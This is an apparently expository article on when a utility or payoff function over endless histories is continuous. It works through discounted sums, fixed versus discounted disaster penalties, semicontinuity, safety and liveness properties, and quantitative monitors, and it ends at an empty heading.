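# Discontinuous payoffs and catastrophic outcomes: why a possible disaster can stop a utility function from being continuous

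## Payoffs on endless histories and what continuity means

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When an agent acts repeatedly with no set end date, each outcome is an endless history of events. The function is continuous if a long enough beginning of the history determines its value to any desired accuracy. Many utility functions in common technical use have this property. A function that subtracts a fixed amount for an irreversible disaster generally lacks it, because the disaster can still happen after any disaster-free beginning, however long.

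A *payoff* is a function that gives each whole history a number. Several fields use payoffs, under different names. In decision theory, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I* treats problems with finitely many actions where the aim is to maximise the expectation of an arbitrary utility function on the sequence of states. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and seeing the results, usually adds up rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, define an objective more broadly, as any function from endless paths to real numbers. Game theorists give each player a payoff on the endless plays of a game. In program verification, where engineers check a system's behaviour against a specification, the payoff might be the longest time a server ever takes to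 answer a request. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, call such a function a quantitative property.

### Histories, prefixes and policies

Time runs in steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. A *history* is an endless sequence of these pairs. A *prefix* is the part of a history up to some step, and a *continuation* of a prefix is any history that begins with it.

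Suppose for simplicity that only two things can happen at a step, written 0 and 1. The prefixes of up to three steps then form a tree:

```
start
├── 0
│   ├── 00
│   │   ├── 000
│   │   └── 001
│   └── 01
│       ├── 010
│       └── 011
└── 1
    ├── 10
    │   ├── 100
    │   └── 101
    └── 11
        ├── 110
        └── 111
```

Each further step doubles the number of prefixes, so there are 8 after three steps and 1,024 after ten. A history is an endless path down the tree, and the continuations of 01 are all the paths that run through 01. With two actions and two observations, each node would have four branches instead of two, but histories would still be endless paths down the tree.

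A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, after every prefix. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), for example, a policy specifies an action, or a probability distribution over actions, given the interaction so far. The environment sets the probability of each observation. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of each prefix, and therefore a probability distribution over histories. The policy's expected payoff is the average payoff under that distribution.

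Neither the payoff nor its continuity involves probabilities. Continuity here is a different condition from the "continuity axiom" of expected utility theory, which concerns whether a small enough chance of a bad outcome is worth taking for a gain.

### Distance between histories, and continuity

Two histories are close if they stay the same for a long time. Their distance is usually defined as 2^−k, where k is the length of their longest common prefix, and a history's distance from itself is 0. Histories that differ at the first step are at distance 1, the maximum. If they agree for three steps and then differ, the distance is 1/8, and if they agree for ten, it is 1/1,024. Only the first difference matters, so two histories that differ only at the fourth step are as far apart as two that differ at every step from the fourth on. The base 2 is a convention, and any other number above 1 would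 make the same payoffs continuous.

The histories within distance 2^−n of a given one are exactly the continuations of its first n steps. Continuity requires nearby histories to have nearby payoffs, so it is a condition on the payoffs of continuations. The *upper bound* after a prefix is the smallest number that no continuation's payoff exceeds, and the *lower bound* is the largest number that no continuation's payoff falls below. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) describes a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that receives one observation at a time and records which values are still possible. The two bounds are the ends of the range of those values.

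A longer prefix has fewer continuations. So as the prefix grows, the upper bound can only fall or stay put, the lower bound can only rise or stay put, and the payoff of the history actually under way always lies between them. A payoff is *continuous* if, along every history, both bounds close in on the payoff. That is the definition in Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that takes AIXI, a theoretical agent built to maximise its expected reward across all computable environments, and replaces the reward sum with any continuous utility function. Write u for the payoff, ω for a history, and L(ω, n) and U(ω, n) for the lower and upper bounds after the first n steps of ω. Then u is continuous if, for every ω,

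> L(ω, n) → u(ω) and U(ω, n) → u(ω) as n → ∞.

In a simple example, the payoff is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the 0s and 1s along a path through the tree. After the prefix 01, the payoff is at least 1/4 and at most 1/2. After any n steps, the gap between the bounds is 2^−n, so the payoff is continuous.

Wyeth and Hutter also give an example of a discontinuous payoff. The steps in this example are numbered from 1, and the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each. If it first chooses 1 at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, once. If it puts off choosing 1 forever, its payoff is 0. But after any finite number of 0s, it could still get almost 1 by choosing 1 late enough, so the upper bound on its payoff is 1 at every prefix of the all-0 history and never falls to 0. In every other history, the first 1 settles the payoff. The payoff is still discontinuous, because a single history is enough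 to make it so.

In that example, only the upper bound fails to converge to the payoff. The lower bound is 0 after every run of 0s, which is also the payoff of choosing 0 forever. One-sided failures like this are common enough that each half of continuity has its own name. A payoff is *upper semicontinuous* if the upper bounds converge to the payoff along every history, and *lower semicontinuous* if the lower bounds do. A continuous payoff is both. Wyeth and Hutter's example is only lower semicontinuous.

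Response times, which Henzinger and colleagues use as examples, show how one half can hold without the other. Suppose a system receives requests and grants them after some number of clock ticks.

- The *shortest* response time in the whole history is upper semicontinuous. Once some request has waited only 3 ticks, the final value can't exceed 3. But the lower bound stays at 0, because a later request might get an immediate answer.
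- The *longest* response time is lower semicontinuous. A wait of 50 ticks guarantees a final value of at least 50, while nothing ever rules out a longer wait to come.
- The *average* response time over the long run is neither. Any finite stretch of good or bad service washes out of a long-run average, so every value from 0 to infinity remains possible after every prefix.

If a payoff function is upper semicontinuous, any false claim that the payoff will be at least v can be refuted by some finite prefix of the history. Lower semicontinuity gives the same guarantee for false claims that the payoff will be at most v. In the verification literature, upper semicontinuous payoffs are called "safe" and lower semicontinuous ones "co-safe". The terms come from an older classification of yes-or-no properties, in which any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps. They imply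 nothing about whether the system is safe in the ordinary sense. Some theorems need only one of these two conditions. For instance, *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs* (2009) proves that two-player games with bounded, lower semicontinuous payoffs have an approximate equilibrium that remains one after every prefix.

### The discounted sum

The standard continuous payoff is the discounted sum of bounded rewards. Each step t brings a reward r_t, here between 0 and 1, and the payoff is

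> r_0 + 0.99 r_1 + 0.99² r_2 + 0.99³ r_3 + …

with 0.99 as the discount factor. If every reward is 1, the total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so no history is worth more than that.

After n steps the agent has banked a definite amount. The most that the rest can add is what it would add if every later reward were 1:

> 0.99^n + 0.99^(n+1) + … = 0.99^n / (1 − 0.99) = 100 × 0.99^n.

The future after n steps can add between 0 and 100 × 0.99^n to the payoff. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by at most 100 × 0.99^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the payoff is continuous. The future is guaranteed to be worth less than 1 when 0.99^n is below 0.01, which means n > ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2. It could still be worth 1.002 after 458 steps, but at most 0.992 after 459.

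| The rest is worth less than | after this many steps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 230 |
| 1 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 688 |
| 0.01 | 917 |

Each extra decimal place of accuracy requires about 229 more steps. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) applies the same argument to rewards that may be negative. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the payoffs of two histories that share their first n steps differ by at most 200 × 0.99^n. This is double the figure above because the rewards at each later step can now differ by up to 2 instead of 1.

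The calculation uses only the size of the rewards and the discount factor, so it also covers reward machines, one of the cases that Yang and colleagues work through. A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps track of earlier events, such as whether a robot has already reached its goal, and the reward for each step depends on the automaton's state. The payoff can therefore depend on the past in complicated ways, but it is still continuous.

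Both assumptions matter. Without a discount factor, an endless sum of rewards between 0 and 1 may be infinite. And if the rewards have no limit, discounting may not make later ones contribute less. For example, if the reward at step t could be as large as 1/0.99^t, its discounted contribution could be as large as 1, however late the step.

### One horizon for all histories

For the discounted sum, 459 steps are enough for an accuracy of 1 along every history. Continuity requires only that, along each history, the bounds eventually come within any given margin, which may take 20 steps on one history and 20 million on another. A payoff is *uniformly continuous* if, for each margin, the same number of steps is enough for all histories. As Yang and colleagues state it, for every margin ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have payoffs within ε of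 each other.

If the agent has finitely many actions and can receive finitely many observations at each step, every continuous payoff is uniformly continuous, because the set of histories is *compact*. Tao's *Compactness and Compactification* introduces compactness through facts that hold for finite sets and can fail for infinite ones. For example, any real-valued function on a finite set has a largest value, while a function on an infinite set may grow without bound. Compact sets can be infinite, but they keep many of these properties, at least for continuous functions. The set of histories is infinite, but it is compact because finitely many options per step allow only finitely many prefixes of each length.

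Given a margin ε, a prefix is *open* if its upper and lower bounds are more than ε apart. Every shorter beginning of an open prefix is also open, because the gap never widens as a prefix grows. Suppose there were no common horizon. Then there would be open prefixes of every length, so infinitely many would lie below the start of the tree. Since the start has only finitely many branches, at least one branch must have infinitely many open prefixes below it. The same reasoning applies at the next node on that branch and at every node after it, which gives an endless path, and so a history, whose prefixes are all open. Along that history the two bounds would never come within ε of each other, which is impossible if the payoff is continuous. So there must be a length at which no prefix is open, and that length is a horizon for all histories.

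This is a special case of the Heine–Cantor theorem, which says that a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous. Boker and colleagues call a payoff "discounting" if it has a common horizon for every margin, even if it contains no discount factor. By that definition, every continuous payoff is discounting when there are finitely many possible observations.

The result fails when a single step offers infinitely many options. Suppose the agent begins by naming a positive whole number k, and its payoff is the 0 or 1 it observes at step k. This payoff is continuous, because every history reaches a point at which its payoff is fixed. But no horizon works for all histories, because the agent can name a number larger than any proposed horizon. Game theorists, whose players often choose from a continuous range, tend to assume a common horizon outright and call this "continuity at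 infinity". *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) describes it as the standard condition for games without a fixed end, and *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (2019) assumes it separately, in addition to continuity. Every finite game and every game with discounting satisfies continuity at infinity.

A horizon lets us ignore the steps that come after it. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses this for AI agents that play a game repeatedly. It proves that the discounted payoff is continuous, cuts the payoff off at a distant enough step, and extends a result about finite games to the endless one. The compactness argument shows that a horizon exists but doesn't give its length. Yang and colleagues add a condition under which a program can compute it. Suppose a program reads a history step by step and prints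 better and better approximations to the payoff, each with a guaranteed margin of error. The program has read only finitely many steps when it prints each approximation, so the payoff must be continuous, and a second program can compute a horizon for any given margin.

### An agent that can proceed or stop

At each step t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, an agent chooses whether to proceed or stop for good. Proceeding at step t earns 0.99^t but carries a *hazard* of 0.0001, which is the chance that a disaster strikes at that step if none has struck before. A disaster reduces the agent's payoff by 1,000 and ends the process. If the agent stops, it earns nothing more and runs no further risk. After a stop or a disaster, the history formally continues with empty steps, so every history is endless.

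The hazard is part of the environment, so the payoff function is the same whether the hazard is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. The payoff combines earnings, which are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, with a penalty for disaster. An agent that proceeds forever without a disaster earns a discounted total of 100. The penalty is 1,000 whether the disaster happens at step 5 or step 5 million. Because the penalty is not discounted, the payoff is discontinuous.

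## Writing a disaster into a payoff and testing it for continuity

In the running example, proceeding forever without a disaster is worth 100. A history that matches this one for a million steps and then ends in disaster is worth about −900. Looking for a mismatch of this kind is usually the quickest way to show that a payoff is discontinuous:

1. Choose a disaster-free history ω along which a disaster always remains possible.
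2. For each n, write down a history h_n that follows ω for n steps and then meets the disaster.
3. Calculate the payoffs u(h_0), u(h_1), u(h_2) and so on, and see whether they approach u(ω).

The histories h_n and ω agree for n steps, so they are at most 2^−n apart, and h_n converges to ω as n grows. If the payoffs u(h_n) don't converge to u(ω), then u is discontinuous at ω.

In the running example, let ω be the history in which the agent proceeds forever without a disaster, and let h_n be the history in which the disaster strikes at step n. The agent still earns 0.99^n at the step of the disaster, so its earnings in h_n are

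> 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^n = 100 − 99 × 0.99^n.

Subtracting the penalty gives u(h_n) = −900 − 99 × 0.99^n. This is −999 for n = 0 and about −936 for n = 100, and it approaches −900 as n grows. The payoff of ω is 100, so the payoff jumps by 1,000 at ω, which is the size of the penalty.

One sequence of histories can prove that a payoff is discontinuous, but proving continuity requires the upper and lower bounds, because they cover all continuations at once. If we had let the agent stop after n steps instead of meeting the disaster, its payoff would have been 100 − 100 × 0.99^n, which approaches 100, and we would have found no discontinuity.

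### When a penalty makes the payoff discontinuous

Write the payoff as a continuous part v, such as discounted earnings, minus a penalty D(t) if the disaster happens at date t. The penalty is never negative, and the disaster happens at most once. Call a date *reachable* from a prefix if some continuation has the disaster at that date. Then the payoff is discontinuous exactly when there is a disaster-free history along which

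- the disaster stays reachable at arbitrarily late dates, and
- the penalties at those dates do not shrink to zero.

Suppose there is such a history ω. Then for some ε > 0, a disaster that lowers the payoff by at least ε is still possible after every prefix of ω. Let h_n be a history that follows ω for n steps and then contains such a disaster. Since v is continuous, v(h_n) approaches v(ω). But u(h_n) is at least ε below v(h_n), while u(ω) equals v(ω), so u(h_n) can't approach u(ω).

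Suppose there is no such history. Once a disaster has happened, the penalty is known and only v remains uncertain. On a disaster-free history, every continuation of the first n steps has either no penalty or the penalty for a reachable date from n on. The largest of these penalties shrinks to zero as n grows. The bounds on v also converge, so the bounds on the whole payoff do too.

The size of the penalty doesn't matter. A fixed penalty of 0.01 makes the payoff discontinuous, with a jump of 0.01, while a penalty that starts at a trillion and shrinks to zero leaves it continuous. Nor does it matter how quickly the penalty shrinks. All four penalties below start at 1,000, for a disaster that can happen at any date:

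| Penalty at date t | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | Limit | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | discontinuous |
| 1,000 × 0.99^t | 366 | 0.04 | 0 | continuous |
| 1,000 / (t + 1) | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0 | continuous |
| 10 + 990 × 0.99^t | 372 | 10.04 | 10 | discontinuous |

The penalty in the last row is close to the ordinary discounted penalty for the first hundred steps, but it never falls below 10. A plot of the early dates would not show the difference that matters.

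A utility function can be continuous even when a catastrophe is possible. Suppose a rocket launches at step 50, can explode only at that step, and an explosion subtracts a million from the payoff. After step 50 we know whether the penalty applies, so the payoff is continuous. The payoff is also continuous if the explosion could happen at any step up to 5,000, although we may have to wait longer to know.

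If each step offers only finitely many actions and observations, we can test continuity without looking for a particular history. The payoff is discontinuous exactly when, for some ε > 0, there is no last date at which a disaster that lowers the payoff by at least ε can happen anywhere in the tree. In that case, infinitely many prefixes can still be followed by such a disaster, and the earlier argument for a common horizon gives an endless history in which this is true of every prefix. The disaster never happens in this history, because it can happen at most once and remains possible after every step.

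The shortcut can fail when a step has infinitely many options, as with the earlier agent that begins by naming a whole number k. If the disaster can strike only at step k, the tree as a whole has no last possible date for it. But each history has only one possible date, so the payoff is continuous even with a fixed penalty.

Lowering the hazard doesn't make the payoff continuous, even if we lower it further at every step, because the payoff doesn't depend on the hazard. We would have to change the penalties for late disasters or exclude histories with late disasters.

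Irreversibility isn't enough to make a payoff discontinuous either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that race to develop AI under the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Time is continuous in their model, but the same reasoning applies. Each firm's payoff is its discounted profit up to the disaster, so the disaster costs a firm only the profits it would have made afterwards. For firms with equal capabilities, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the discount rate is higher than the rate at which profits can grow, so the profits after date t, discounted to the start, shrink towards zero as t increases. They leave wider social losses out of the firms' payoffs, and note that including them would make a slower pace easier to sustain. A fixed social loss would also make the payoffs discontinuous.

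A payoff can contain a discount factor and still be discontinuous if the discount applies to the wrong quantity. In an example that Boker and colleagues call a discounted safety property, a history that never breaks a certain rule gets a payoff of 1, and any other history gets a payoff that depends on when it first breaks the rule. If a first violation after k steps gives a payoff of 1 − 2^−k, the loss is 2^−k, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the payoff is continuous. If it gives a payoff of 2^−k, the loss is 1 − 2^−k, which grows towards 1, so the payoff is discontinuous.

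### The bounds in the running example

After n safe steps, the best continuation is to proceed forever without a disaster, for a total of 100. The worst is a disaster at step n, because a later one would leave the agent with more earnings. The bounds with a fixed penalty are therefore

> lower: −900 − 99 × 0.99^n, upper: 100.

If the penalty is also discounted, a disaster at step n costs 1,000 × 0.99^n, and the bounds are

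> lower: 100 − 1,099 × 0.99^n, upper: 100.

| Safe steps so far | Earned so far | Lower bound, fixed penalty | Lower bound, discounted penalty | Upper bound, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −999 | −999 | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4 | −936 | −302 | 100 |
| 500 | 99.3 | −901 | 92.8 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 99.996 | −900 | 99.95 | 100 |

With the fixed penalty, only earnings raise the lower bound, by less than 99 in total, and the gap between the bounds never falls below 1,000. With the discounted penalty, the gap is 1,099 × 0.99^n, which falls below 1 after 697 steps. With earnings alone, this would take 459 steps.

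With the fixed penalty, the upper bound still equals the payoff of proceeding forever. In every other history, the agent eventually stops or meets the disaster, and from then on both bounds equal the payoff. So the payoff is upper semicontinuous, and lower semicontinuity fails only at the history in which the agent proceeds forever.

A programmer may discount a disaster penalty without meaning to. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a paper on robots that learn with little supervision, labels states as reversible or irreversible. At any step that leads to an irreversible state, it replaces the usual reward with one slightly below the lowest normal reward. Suppose we did the same in the running example and gave the agent −10 at every step from the disaster on. Valued at the time of the disaster, these penalties would total −10/(1 − 0.99) = −1,000. Valued from step 0, a disaster at step t would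 lower the payoff by only 1,000 × 0.99^t. This amount shrinks to zero as t grows, so the payoff is continuous even though the punishment lasts forever. Whether a disaster should be discounted this way is a separate question, which comes up again in the decision about repairing the payoff.

### Four kinds of discontinuity

The running example is a *dated disaster*, which can happen at any date. Without the earnings, the payoff is −1,000 if the disaster ever happens and 0 if it never does. After any disaster-free prefix, the lower and upper bounds on the payoff are still −1,000 and 0.

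A disaster can also be a failure to ever do something. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an online essay about utility functions on infinite binary sequences, discusses the procrastination paradox, in which an agent can press a button at any step and gets a payoff of 1 if it ever does and 0 if it never does. At every step, waiting seems harmless because the agent can still press the button later. But if it always reasons this way, it never presses the button and gets 0.

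The essay applies the sequence test to this payoff. Let h_n be the history in which the agent presses the button only at step n. As n grows, these histories approach the one in which the agent never presses it. Each h_n has payoff 1, but the limit has payoff 0, so the payoff is not continuous. After any number of steps without a press, the lower bound on the final payoff is still 0 and the upper bound is still 1. Never pressing has payoff 0, which matches the limit of the lower bounds but not that of the upper bounds, so the payoff is lower semicontinuous but not upper semicontinuous.

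Multiplying the button's payoff by −1,000 gives the payoff of the dated disaster. A press becomes a disaster that lowers the payoff by 1,000 at any date, and the upper and lower bounds swap. The essay's proposal that every utility function should be upper semicontinuous would rule out the button but still allow a fixed penalty for a dated disaster.

Wyeth and Hutter's example from the previous section, in which acting at step t earns 1 − 1/t and never acting earns 0, has the same bounds as the button before the agent acts. Here, though, waiting brings a small gain. We can split the payoff into two parts:

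- a loss of 1/t for acting at step t, which shrinks to zero, so this part is continuous;
- a loss of 1 for never acting, which causes the discontinuity.

If never acting were worth 1 instead of 0, the payoff would be continuous. Pressing the button at any step earns the full 1. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, every action earns less than 1 and some later action always earns more. This difference affects whether a best policy exists.

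Now suppose that any finite number of failures is harmless, but the agent loses 1,000 if it fails infinitely often. After any prefix, the agent might never fail again, or it might fail at every later step, so the bounds on the payoff are always −1,000 and 0. If a history contains finitely many failures, the payoff is 0 but the lower bound stays at −1,000, so the payoff is not lower semicontinuous. If a history contains infinitely many, the payoff is −1,000 but the upper bound stays at 0, so the payoff is not upper semicontinuous either.

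Boker and colleagues place payoffs like this on the second level of a hierarchy whose first level consists of the upper semicontinuous and the lower semicontinuous payoffs. We can build this one from first-level payoffs. For each k, let u_k be the upper semicontinuous payoff that is −1,000 if any failure occurs after step k and 0 otherwise. The largest of u_0, u_1, u_2, ... is 0 if the failures eventually stop and −1,000 if they never do, which is the payoff we started with. One of Boker and colleagues' examples, the "tail-minimal response time", also ignores finitely many exceptions. It is the shortest time in which a system answers a request, disregarding any finite number of unusually quick answers.

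Both bounds can also fail on a single history. Streufert (2023), in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, describes three small games in which a player repeatedly chooses "in" or "out". Choosing "out" ends the game, and choosing "in" forever earns 0.

- Bob gets −1 whenever he leaves, so his payoff is a dated disaster.
- Ann gets 1 whenever she leaves, so her payoff has the same form as the button.
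- Eda gets 1 if she leaves at an even-numbered node and −1 if she leaves at an odd-numbered one.

If Eda stays in forever, her payoff is 0, but her bounds remain at −1 and 1. Streufert divides continuity into two conditions. "Upper-convergence" requires that possible gains relative to the history's payoff vanish along every history, and "lower-convergence" requires the same of possible losses.

| Payoff | History to test | Its payoff | Bounds along it | What holds |
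|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 if a disaster ever happens | no disaster | 0 | −1,000 and 0 | upper semicontinuous only |
| 1 if the button is ever pressed | never pressed | 0 | 0 and 1 | lower semicontinuous only |
| 1 − 1/t for acting at step t | never acts | 0 | 0 and 1 | lower semicontinuous only |
| −1,000 for infinitely many failures | no failures | 0 | −1,000 and 0 | neither |
| | fails at every step | −1,000 | −1,000 and 0 | |

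### A bonus for living forever

A payoff can be discontinuous even if it includes no disaster. Suppose a life of T years is worth 1 − e^(−T/100) and an endless life is worth 2. A hundred years are worth about 0.63 and five hundred about 0.993. As T grows, the value of a finite life approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the payoff jumps from a limit of 1 to 2 when life is endless.

While the person is alive, the upper bound is 2, because the life might be endless. The lower bound is what the life would be worth if it ended now, which approaches 1 as the life goes on. An endless life has a payoff of 2, so the payoff is upper semicontinuous but not lower semicontinuous, as with a dated disaster.

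A bonus for living forever is equivalent to a dated disaster in which the disaster is death. If we measure utility relative to an endless life, the penalty for dying after T years is 1 + e^(−T/100). This penalty shrinks towards 1 as T grows, but never falls below it.

If an endless life were worth exactly 1, the payoff would be continuous. If it were worth only 0.5, long finite lives would be better than an endless one, and the payoff would be lower semicontinuous but not upper semicontinuous. When nearby payoffs approach a single value, as they do here, we can tell which half of continuity fails by comparing that value with the payoff of the endless history.

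### Common errors

**The penalty can be applied at the wrong time.** A disaster may become unavoidable long before anyone sees any harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it isn't itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. A disaster in our sense happens when the agent enters such a state.

Suppose the agent enters an irrecoverable state at step 50 and the harm appears at step 70. The discounted penalty is 605 if we apply it on entry, but 495 if we wait until the harm appears. A delay of 459 steps would remove more than 99% of it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes a single maximum delay for all irrecoverable states. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses a similar limit and proves that a large enough finite penalty can keep an agent away from failure. The size needed depends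 on the longest time to failure and the discount rate, among other things.

With a fixed penalty, the delay doesn't change the total payoff, but it can lead to wrong bounds on it. If the agent keeps earning until the harm appears at step 70, its payoff is already certain to be about −949 after step 50. Until then, someone who waits for visible harm would still give 100 as the upper bound.

Software can also cancel the discounting without anyone noticing. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that divides the penalty for exceeding a safety limit at step t by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. When the program later multiplies each reward by γ^t, the two factors cancel, and a breach of a given size lowers the total by the same amount at any date. In the running example, the program would record a penalty of about 2,700 at step 100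 and about 23 million at step 1,000, and each would subtract exactly 1,000 from the total. The code would appear to calculate an ordinary discounted sum, but the payoff would be discontinuous because the rewards are unbounded.

A disaster that ends the process can also cancel other penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a paper on training robots to move and handle objects on the Moon, examines a method that treats a broken constraint as a chance that the training run ends. The method multiplies the whole reward for that step, including any penalties for other unwanted behaviour, by the chance that the run continues. When the run is certain to end, those penalties disappear. The paper avoids this by making every reward term non-negative, so that ending a run can only reduce the total.

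If the same thing happened to the penalty of 1,000 in the running example, a disaster at step n would reduce the payoff only by the lost future earnings, 99 × 0.99^n. The payoff would pass the continuity test, but only because the program had dropped the penalty.

Yang and colleagues list the sum of rewards up to a fixed step as one of the two classic objectives in reinforcement learning, alongside the discounted sum. The fixed-step sum is continuous because nothing after the last step counts. So if a simulation stops after 1,000 steps, the payoff it calculates is continuous even when the payoff as defined is not, because the simulation leaves out any later disaster.

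We can detect this by changing the cut-off. With the discounted penalty, we need 697 steps to know, to within 1, the payoff of proceeding forever, whether the simulation runs for 1,000 steps or 10,000. With the fixed penalty, we need 1,000 steps in the shorter simulation and 10,000 in the longer one. If the required number of steps keeps growing with the cut-off, the payoff is continuous only because of the cut-off. A cut-off may be justified, for example if a mission really ends after 1,000 steps, but then the definition of the payoff should include the end date.

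**Treating a recoverable loss as irreversible.** *When to Ask for Help* reserves its special penalty for states it labels irreversible. The distinction also affects continuity. Suppose the agent earns nothing more after a disaster but can repair the damage at any later step, and a repair cancels the 1,000 loss. After a disaster at step 5, a payoff written for an irreversible disaster would be settled at about −994, even though a later repair would leave the agent with the 6 or so it had earned.

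If the agent never repairs the damage, its payoff is −994, but the upper bound stays at about 6 forever. The lower bound still doesn't converge to the payoff on the disaster-free history, so the payoff is now neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. A deadline for repairs would make it upper semicontinuous again. If the agent had 30 steps to repair the damage, the loss would become irreversible when the deadline passed, and the disaster would be dated to that step.

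Sometimes the penalty is permanent but the agent can still earn rewards afterwards. A disaster at step 0 would then leave it with up to −900 instead of −999. The payoff would still be discontinuous, but the lower bound we calculated earlier would no longer describe the result of an immediate disaster followed by normal work. *Safe Value Functions* allows for such cases by requiring a larger penalty to deter failure, which offsets the rewards the agent can still collect.

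## Working out what a finite history settles

Suppose the agent in the running example has proceeded for 1,000 steps without a disaster. That rules out a disaster at any of those steps, but not at a later one, and the same would be true after a million safe steps. A disaster takes only one step to show up, so a finite history can prove that it has happened. But a finite history can prove that it will never happen only if the agent has stopped.

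The bounds on the payoff are lopsided in the same way. If the agent proceeds safely forever, the upper bound matches the payoff, but the lower bound stays about 1,000 below it.

### Safety properties

In program verification, a property is a condition that each history either meets or violates. It is a *safety property* if every violation has a finite witness, which is a prefix with no continuation that meets the condition. "The disaster never happens" is a safety property, and any prefix that contains the disaster is a witness. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer may still come after any prefix. It is a *liveness property*, meaning that every finite prefix has some continuation that meets the condition.

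Alpern and Schneider showed in 1985 that the safety properties are exactly the closed sets of histories. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The set of disaster-free histories is closed. If a sequence of them converges to a history h, then histories far enough along the sequence match h through any given step t. A disaster in h at step t would therefore appear in those histories too, but they are disaster-free, so h must be as well. The set of histories that contain a disaster is not closed, because if the first disaster comes later and later in a convergent sequence of them, the limit has no disaster.

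Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, we might require a delivery robot never to crash (safety) and to deliver its parcel eventually (liveness). We can tell from a finite record that the robot has crashed or that it has delivered the parcel, but not that it will never crash or will never deliver the parcel.

### From properties to payoffs

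Henzinger and colleagues extend the definition from conditions to numbers by calling a payoff safe if every false claim of the form "the payoff is at least v" has a finite witness. Upper semicontinuity guarantees such witnesses, as the first section noted, and Henzinger and colleagues prove that no weaker condition does. If the upper bounds set by longer and longer prefixes converge to a number c above the payoff, then "the payoff is at least c" is false, but no prefix refutes it.

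Boker and colleagues show that we can also test a real-valued payoff one threshold at a time. It is safe exactly when "the payoff is at least v" is a safety property for every v. In the running example, these properties look like this:

| Claim | Histories that meet it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| payoff at least −500 | no disaster ever | a disaster |
| payoff at least 50 | no disaster, and the agent proceeds for at least 69 steps | a disaster, or an earlier stop |
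| payoff at least 100 | the agent proceeds forever without a disaster | a disaster, or any stop |

In the other direction, "the payoff is at most −500" means that the disaster happens at some point. If the agent proceeds safely forever, this claim is false, but no prefix refutes it.

A payoff may also combine something a finite history can settle with something it can't. Henzinger and colleagues prove that every payoff is the smaller of a safe payoff and a live one. A payoff is live if, for every complete history whose value is below the maximum, there is some v for which the claim "the value is at least v" is false but no prefix can refute it. In one of their examples, the payoff is a server's long-run average response time if no response takes longer than n clock ticks, and 0 otherwise. The safe part is n until a response breaks the limit and 0 from then on. The live part tracks the average,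 and no finite record settles anything about that.

### What a monitor can report

We can now apply the ghost monitor, the imaginary device that records which values remain possible, to a disaster payoff. We leave out the earnings, so the payoff is −1,000 if the disaster ever happens and 0 otherwise.

| What has happened so far | Values still possible | "No disaster ever" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1,000 and 0 | open |
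| 10 safe steps | −1,000 and 0 | open |
| 10 billion safe steps | −1,000 and 0 | open |
| a disaster | −1,000 | refuted |
| a stop without a disaster | 0 | proved |

A real monitor has to output something at each step, usually a single number. Henzinger and Saraç (2021), in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, study monitors that keep revising their output as the history grows. They prove that a monitor can converge to the exact payoff on every history without ever raising its output if and only if the payoff is upper semicontinuous. In the running example, such a monitor outputs 100 until the agent stops or the disaster strikes, then switches to the final payoff, so a user who sees 100 can't tell whether it is final.

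Readers who look up this theorem may want to check the definitions, because the sources disagree about the terms. Henzinger and Saraç call upper semicontinuous payoffs "continuous" and lower semicontinuous ones "co-continuous", but Boker and colleagues reverse the names when describing that usage.

If its output may rise as well as fall, a monitor can handle payoffs that are neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. Suppose the payoff is −1,000 if there are infinitely many failures and 0 otherwise. A monitor could output −1,000 after each failure and 0 after every other step. If the failures eventually stop, the output settles at 0. If they never stop, the output keeps returning to −1,000. In both cases, the payoff is the lowest value the monitor outputs infinitely often. But the outputs up to any given step don't rule out either payoff.

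Henzinger and Saraç note that a monitor can be guaranteed to eventually give a final answer about a yes-or-no property only if the property and its negation are both safety properties. If there are also finitely many options at each step, the common horizon from the first section applies, so there is a deadline by which the monitor can answer for every history. For example, if the rocket can explode only at step 50, the monitor can decide by then whether "the rocket never explodes" is true. There is no such deadline for "the disaster never happens" in the running example, because the agent can proceed for as long as it likes.

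Many papers therefore use a weaker definition, in which a property is monitorable if, after every prefix, at least one finite continuation would settle whether the property holds. "The disaster never happens" is monitorable in this sense because a disaster would prove it false. A system can thus meet a monitorable safety requirement forever without any finite history proving that it always will.

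### Monitors with an error bound

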